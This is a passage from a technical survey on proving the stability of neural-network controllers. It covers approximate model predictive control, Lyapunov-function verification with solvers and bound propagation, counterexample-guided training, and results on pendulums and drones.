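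Tolerating the network's error shrinks the region in which the controller can plan. In the paper's second example, a drone moving vertically, the predictive controller plans 30 steps ahead and must leave room for errors that could grow at every step. By the end of the plan, this margin removes about 31 per cent of the permitted altitude range and 37 per cent of the velocity range.

The reactor's network computed an input in 0.59 milliseconds, 35 times faster than the optimiser. The reactor does not need this speed because its sampling period is 30 seconds, but the speed might matter for a faster plant or on a weaker processor.

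Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*, prove two stability results. If the network alone controls the plant, the controller's cost falls by an amount proportional to ‖x‖², minus a constant that grows with the worst error, so the plant converges only to a neighbourhood of the target. If the controller switches to a linear law near the target, the plant is asymptotically stable, provided the constant is smaller than the decrease available where the switch happens. They warn that the switch can briefly disturb the plant.

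Their test plant has two state variables and an input between −2 and 2. To meet the condition, they limited the error to 0.00026, less than 0.01% of the input range. They generated 6 million samples and trained a network with eight hidden layers of 256 to 512 neurons. Computing an input then took 0.028 milliseconds instead of 2.06.

The researchers did not establish the error bound for every state. They simulated trajectories from 100,000 random starting states, and the error stayed within the limit throughout 90.95 per cent of them. From this they conclude, with 99.999 per cent confidence, that the stability proof applies to at least 90.5 per cent of starting states. Yet all 500,000 trajectories simulated in a further test converged, which suggests that the limit on the error is much stricter than necessary.

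Li, Swensen and Hosseinzadeh (2025), in *Provably-Stable Neural Network-Based Control of Nonlinear Systems*, simplify the predictive controller before training a network to imitate it. At each step, their optimiser linearises the plant at the current state and predicts only one step ahead. It chooses an input and a matrix P, which defines V, so that V decreases on the linearised model by at least a fixed multiple of the distance to the target. Because P changes from step to step, V could jump upwards, so the objective includes V² to penalise matrices that would cause such a jump.

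This controller achieves only practical stability even before a network replaces it, because the proof bounds the linearisation error by a constant. The network has the same kind of guarantee, and one design parameter sets how close to the target the plant must come. The method does not enforce limits on the state or input. Li, Swensen and Hosseinzadeh tested it on a simulated pendulum and a real Parrot Bebop 2 drone, and report that the network improved computing efficiency by about 319 per cent.

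*Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) also derives conditions for practical stability, and notes that a small approximation error does not in general guarantee stability or constraint satisfaction.

A more direct remedy is to require more accuracy near the target than far from it. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) does this with functions that rescale the network's input and output according to the state, so that the permitted error varies with the state. It also derives how many layers and neurons are enough for a given accuracy. In the one-dimensional example, with a uniform bound, the error must be below 0.002 everywhere to bring the plant within 0.001 of the target. If the permitted error is instead |x|, the network may be wrong by 0.5 at x = 0.5 but by only 0.001 at x = 0.001. The paper finds that with such bounds, a smaller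 network can suffice when the plant has to reach a small set around the target.

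## Neural controllers certified by automated verifiers

The exact programs that compare a network with a predictive controller require a linear plant, but pendulums and drones have nonlinear dynamics. Most learned controllers also don't imitate an existing controller that they could be compared with. Automated verifiers instead divide the region into cells and check the decrease condition directly on each one, so no single Lipschitz constant has to cover the worst state in the whole region.

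### Solvers and bounds

To prove that V falls throughout a region, an engineer can use a satisfiability solver to search for a state where it does not. The solver dReal accepts formulas over the real numbers that contain sines, exponentials and products. It encloses each expression in an interval, discards boxes of states where the formula cannot be true, and splits the remaining boxes. If no box remains, V falls throughout the region. Any remaining box contains a counterexample only up to a numerical tolerance, so it may be a false alarm.

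Mixed-integer programs describe ReLU networks exactly, but they cannot contain a sine. Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, therefore divide the region into boxes and replace the plant's next state in each box with linear lower and upper bounds. (This Wu did not write the reactor studies.) The solver may choose any next state between the bounds. When it finds a state where V appears not to decrease, the algorithm checks that state with the true formula. If V does decrease there, the algorithm splits the box and searches again with tighter bounds.

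The third method, bound propagation, gives up exactness for speed. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial, computes a linear function of the state that bounds the decrease in V from below throughout a cell. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to calculate. If this minimum is positive, the cell passes, and otherwise the verifier splits the cell. Each bound takes about as long to compute as one gradient in training, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of cells at once.

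### The bounds on a single cell

In the Euler model of the one-dimensional plant with h = 0.1, u = −3x and V = |x|, V falls by 0.2x per step. The smallest decrease in the cell from 0.50 to 0.52 is therefore 0.100.

The grid test evaluates the decrease at the centre, where it is 0.102. The composed constant for the Euler model is 1.1 × (3 + 1) + 1 = 5.4, and the centre is 0.01 from the edge, so the margin is 0.054. The test therefore proves a decrease of only 0.102 − 0.054 = 0.048.

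Interval arithmetic works forwards through the formula and calculates a range for each quantity:

- The input −3x lies between −1.56 and −1.50.
- The term 1.1x lies between 0.550 and 0.572.
- The next state, 1.1x + 0.1u, lies between 0.394 and 0.422.

V is therefore at least 0.50 before the step and at most 0.422 after it, so it decreases by at least 0.078. The missing 0.022 comes from combining the largest value of 1.1x, at x = 0.52, with the weakest input, at x = 0.50, even though no single state produces both.

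Linear bound propagation works backwards from the output and inserts the cell's limits only at the end. The present and next states are both positive in this cell, so the decrease is x − x⁺. Substituting x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u gives −0.1x − 0.1u, and substituting u = −3x gives 0.2x. At the lower end of the cell this is 0.100, which is the true minimum.

The advantage grows with cell size. To cover the states from 0.05 to 1, the grid test needs at least 41 cells, interval arithmetic needs 18, and linear bounds need one.

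A neural network adds bends, which the verifier has to enclose between straight lines. Suppose the policy pushes harder beyond 0.51, so that u = −3x − 3y with y = max(0, x − 0.51). The decrease becomes 0.2x + 0.3y. In this cell z = x − 0.51 lies between −0.01 and 0.01, and

αz ≤ y ≤ 0.5z + 0.005

for any α between 0 and 1. Because y has a positive coefficient, the verifier uses the lower line. With α = 1 it proves a decrease of 0.097, and with α = 0 it proves the true minimum of 0.100. The α in the verifier's name refers to its search for the best slopes. Splitting the cell at 0.51 would remove the problem altogether, since y is exactly linear on either side.

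The verifier approximates a sine with tangents and chords, and a product of two variables with planes. The approximation errors shrink as the cells get smaller.

### Local Lipschitz constants

A common bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the norms of its weight matrices, which can exceed the true constant even for a tiny network. For example, two ReLU neurons can represent u = −3x as −3 max(0, x) + 3 max(0, −x). The product of the norms is 6, twice the true constant, because it does not account for only one neuron being active at a time.

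A verifier can instead bound the slope within one cell. Li and colleagues describe how α,β-CROWN adds the steps of the chain rule to the formula and then bounds the gradient like any other quantity. In the example, if the verifier can only bound the policy's slope in the cell between −3.5 and −2.5, the decrease in V has a slope of at most 0.25. This local constant reduces the margin from 0.054 to 0.0025, which leaves a proven decrease of 0.0995 in the cell.

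Wei and colleagues also use limits on second derivatives. They note that interval methods often give useless bounds on large domains, so they build their own from Taylor expansions. Suppose V = x² in the same cell. V falls by 0.0936 at the centre, but the composed constant, now 10.8, requires a margin of 0.108, so the grid test fails. Expanding around the centre gives a lower bound on the decrease of 0.0936 − 0.0037 − 0.00004 = 0.0899, and the true minimum is 0.0900. The last term, which covers the curvature, shrinks with the square of the cell's width.

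### Training on counterexamples

Verification is useful only if training produces a V and a policy that can pass it. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019) trained a neural V together with a linear policy for continuous-time plants. They used dReal to find violations and added these to the training data, a loop called counterexample-guided synthesis. Zhou and colleagues later did the same.

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) used mixed-integer programs to extend the approach to discrete time. The plant model had to be a ReLU network too, so their certificate applies to that network and not directly to the plant.

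Wu and colleagues removed this restriction with their linear bounds on the dynamics, and they made the search for counterexamples much faster by using projected gradient descent. This method starts from random states and moves each one in the direction in which the violation grows fastest, keeping it inside the region, but it can miss violations. The exact solver runs only after a round of training with this method, and its counterexamples stay in the training data permanently.

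On an inverted pendulum with torque limited to 6 newton-metres, training and verification took 8 seconds on average and succeeded in all ten runs. The certified area of the state space averaged 61. When Wu and colleagues ran the 2019 method with the same limit, it took almost nine minutes on average, succeeded in 20 per cent of runs and certified an average area of 13. Part of the difference arises because the older method works in continuous time and they gave it a smaller region to check.

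The lightweight search explains much of the speed. Without it, the pendulum task took more than 300 seconds. Replacing the mixed-integer solver with dReal made little difference on the pendulum, but on a vehicle-steering task with a policy initialised by reinforcement learning, every run with dReal reached the ten-minute limit without a certificate.

Wu and colleagues also reported the first automatically certified controller for a drone with six state variables. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* later found an error in the code. The verifier should have skipped only a small box around the target, where every variable is below 0.1 in size, but it skipped every state where at least one variable was. In a box from −1 to 1 in six dimensions, that is 47 per cent of the volume. The skipped states also split the rest of the box into 64 disconnected corners, so a drone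 cannot reach the target without crossing unchecked states. With the error corrected, the code no longer finished training on this drone.

### Larger regions and faster proofs

Until 2024, these methods usually required V to fall throughout a chosen box and then looked for a level set inside it. This is stricter than necessary, since the box may contain states from which no controller can recover. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* instead requires that, for each state in the box, either V is at least ρ, so the state lies outside the certified set, or V falls by the required fraction and the next state is still in the box. A bisection search finds the largest ρ that meets this requirement.

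For a drone moving in a vertical plane, this change made certification possible. The gradient search found violations throughout training under the old requirement, but under the new one it eventually found none, and α,β-CROWN then completed the proof. This computationally demanding verifier did not have to run during training.

The same work certified controllers that do not measure the full state. One drone had only a lidar sensor, which measures distances along several rays, and a second network estimated the state from these readings. The proof has to cover the four true state variables and the four estimation errors, so the verifier must search eight dimensions.

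*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* uses the verifier's bounds during training. A network trained only on individual counterexamples may satisfy the condition everywhere and still be hard to verify, because the bounds on its violations are loose. The method divides the box into cells and trains the network to reduce the upper bound on the violation in each cell. After each pass through the data, it splits the cells that still fail. The training objective also penalises a certified set that is too small, because a V so large that almost no state lies inside the set would be a trivial solution.

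The table gives the certified volume of the state space and the verification time, which excludes training time. The figures for Wu and colleagues come from a later check of their networks with α,β-CROWN.

| System | State variables | Wu and colleagues | *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* | *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* |
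|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 53 in 11 s | 239 in 33 s | 505 in 2 s |
| Vehicle steering | 2 | 14 in 12 s | 18 in 39 s | 21 in 3 s |
| Pendulum on a cart | 4 | 0.037 in 2.2 min | – | 1.35 in 3 s |
| Planar drone | 6 | – | 3.3 in 1.1 h | 54 in 49 s |
| Planar drone with lidar | 8 | – | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ in 8.9 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ in 0.8 h |

The pendulum's certified set now covers 88 per cent of the box under study. The lidar drone's set has 164 times its previous volume, but in eight dimensions that makes it only 1.9 times as wide along each axis. It fills about 0.1 per cent of the box.

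Part of the speed comes from reusing the cells that training already created. For the lidar drone, training ended with 20 million cells, of which 94 per cent already passed. Splitting the rest brought the total number of cells the verifier visited to 2.7 billion. The verifier did not finish in 12 hours when it started from the undivided box. Training became slower, taking 1.5 hours instead of 8 minutes for the six-variable drone, so the total time for that system was slightly longer than with the older method. For the lidar drone, the total fell from 9 hours to 2.8.

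These results are still limited to small systems. Both 2024 papers name the number of state variables as the main obstacle, and the largest system in either has eight.

### The neighbourhood of the target

To avoid numerical failures near the target, Chang, Roohi and Gao and Zhou and colleagues excluded a small ball around it from verification. Dai, Landry and colleagues instead allowed a small violation of the Lyapunov condition. Neither choice alone shows how the plant behaves near the target.

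Wu and colleagues prove what follows from leaving out a ball of radius ε. They require V to fall by at least a fixed amount ζ at every step outside the ball. V starts at some value V(x₀) and cannot become negative there, so the plant must enter the ball after at most about V(x₀)/ζ steps. It may leave again, but one step can take it only a limited distance. If the policy outputs the correct input at the target, the plant eventually stays in the level set V ≤ c₂ε, where

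c₂ = max(L_V, 1) × L_f × max(1, L_π).

Here the next state changes by at most L_f times the larger of the change in state and the change in input. For the Euler model of the one-dimensional plant with h = 0.1, L_f is 1.2 and c₂ is 3.6. With ε = 0.1, the theorem guarantees that the plant ends up within 0.36 of the target, although in this example it never leaves the ball.

This is practical stability with explicit constants. The paper adds that a small enough ε brings the plant as close to the target as desired. That holds only if the same V and policy pass the check for the smaller ε. In the experiments, the networks passed for ε = 0.1.

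Linear bounds can sometimes cover the last cell as well. Suppose V must fall by at least 10 per cent per step on the Euler model, so that 0.9|x| − |0.8x| must not be negative. On a cell from −0.01 to 0.01, the verifier bounds the two terms separately. The first can be as low as 0 and the second as high as 0.008, so the lower bound on the difference is −0.008. A smaller cell centred on zero reduces this violation but never removes it. If the verifier splits the cell at zero, both terms become linear on each half and the difference is 0.1|x|, which is never negative. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* modified α,β-CROWN to prefer splits at the target because the bounds have to be tightest there. With several state variables, the next state can still change sign within a cell that touches the target, and a tolerance may be necessary.

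For continuous-time plants, Li and colleagues exclude a small level set, V ≤ c₁, instead of a ball. If V falls at a rate of at least κV between this set and an outer one, V ≤ c₂, and the plant cannot escape through the sides of the box, the plant reaches the inner set and stays there. With c₂ = 100c₁ and κ = 0.1 per second, this takes at most 46 seconds. Using a level set avoids the extra constant in the theorem of Wu and colleagues, because the plant cannot leave a level set if V is falling on its boundary.

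### Letting V rise for a few steps

A pendulum with a weak motor has to swing back and forth before it can reach the upright position, and a V that falls at every step of that motion is hard to find. The condition used by Long and colleagues, which extended the range of discount factors in the linear example, permits temporary increases. Write x₁ to x_M for the next M states. The condition is

(σ₁V(x₁) + … + σ_M V(x_M)) / M < V(x),

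where the weights σ are not negative and average at least 1. If all M later values were at least V(x), their weighted average would be too. At least one of them must therefore be lower, and the argument can start again from that state. The plant can leave the certified level set for a few steps, so the verifier must also check that these intermediate states stay inside the box.

With constant weights, the condition is equivalent to an ordinary decrease of a different function. For two steps with weights 0.4 and 1.6, let W(x) = V(x) + 0.8V(x₁). Then

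W(x₁) − W(x) = 0.2V(x₁) + 0.8V(x₂) − V(x),

which is negative exactly when the two-step condition holds. Long and colleagues propose another function, V(x) + βV(x₁) with β below 0.2 for these weights, but it does not always fall. If V goes from 1 to 4 and then to 0.1, the two-step condition holds, yet their function rises from at most 1.8 to at least 4. Their stability theorem does not depend on this function.

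The condition was applied to policies from three reinforcement-learning methods. V combined the policy's learned estimate of future cost with a correction network, and another network chose the weights at each state. For the pendulum, the condition used 15 steps and held at all 10,000 test states, which excluded a ball of radius 0.05 around the target. For a pole on a cart, it used 20 steps and held at all 1,000,000 test states, which excluded a ball of radius 0.5.

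This is strong evidence but not a proof. If 10,000 random states all pass, the share of failing states is below 0.03 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but the plant could still get stuck in a region that small. Long and colleagues say that formal verification of these policies, whose weights vary by state, is still too demanding for existing tools.

They did obtain formal proofs for small controllers trained together with V, using constant weights and at most three steps. Going from one step to three increased the certified volume from 43 to 90 for the pendulum, from 21.8 to 23.9 for vehicle steering, and from 103 to 114 for the planar drone. Verification took longer with more steps. For the pendulum, the single-step methods in the table achieved certified volumes of 239 and 505 under the same torque limit, so better training helped more than additional steps.

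Looking further ahead also makes the proof more sensitive to model error, which can accumulate from step to step, as it does in a predictive controller's plan.

### The time step and the real plant

All the discrete-time proofs in the table apply to formulas that approximate the system's motion by computing its next state. For the pendulum, vehicle steering and the pendulum on a cart, the formula is a 0.05-second Euler step. For the six-variable drone, it is a 0.01-second step with an extra term for the effect of acceleration on position and angle. For the lidar drone, it is a 0.01-second Euler step. Long and colleagues use 0.05-second Euler steps for all three of their formally verified systems, including the drone, so their drone results are not comparable with those in the table.

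Whether the approximation matters depends on the plant. The steered vehicle turns slowly enough that an Euler step misplaces it by only a few millimetres. At full torque, however, the pendulum accelerates at 160 radians per second squared, so its angular velocity changes by 8 radians per second in one step and the Euler model leaves out about 0.2 radians (11°) of the movement. For Long and colleagues' drone, the Euler step can get the pitch angle wrong by up to 0.15 radians, even if both the present and the next state are in the box.

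Near the upright position, the torque is small and the approximation is much better. Wu and colleagues start training for the pendulum from a linear policy. With that policy, the eigenvalues are 0.94 and −0.37 for the Euler model and 0.94 and −0.31 for the exact sampled model, so both models are stable. This calculation does not cover the trained policy or the large angles that make up most of the certified set.

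A shorter step would make the model more accurate but the decrease condition harder to verify. On the one-dimensional plant at h = 0.01, V falls by only 0.010 at x = 0.50, so interval arithmetic fails on the cell from 0.50 to 0.52 and needs cells about nine times narrower. Linear bounds still prove the full decrease of 0.010, but with a real network their approximation errors would also have to be smaller.

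None of the networks in the table has a proof that includes model error. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* states that it assumes known dynamics, and the output-feedback proofs allow for uncertainty only in the initial state and its estimate. The certificates cover every state of the model in the certified set, but applying them to a real machine would require a further argument about the Euler error and the model error.

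The verifiers themselves could handle both. α,β-CROWN accepts any formula built from its supported operations, so a designer could replace the Euler step with a Runge–Kutta step. For the remaining error, Li and colleagues give a theorem for plants with a bounded disturbance w. It requires

V(f(x, w)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where ψ(w) never exceeds a limit v. If v/κ is at most ρ, a plant that starts in the certified set V < ρ cannot leave it. As with a numerical tolerance, the inequality guarantees only that V eventually falls to about v/κ. For the Euler model at h = 0.1 with an error of up to 0.01 per step, v/κ is 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, close to the radius of 0.053 that the general inequality gave with the sampling error included.

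The verifier must search over w as an additional input. If every state variable has its own error, verifying a six-variable drone model becomes a twelve-dimensional search. Subtracting the fixed margin L_V ε instead keeps the search at six dimensions but is more conservative.
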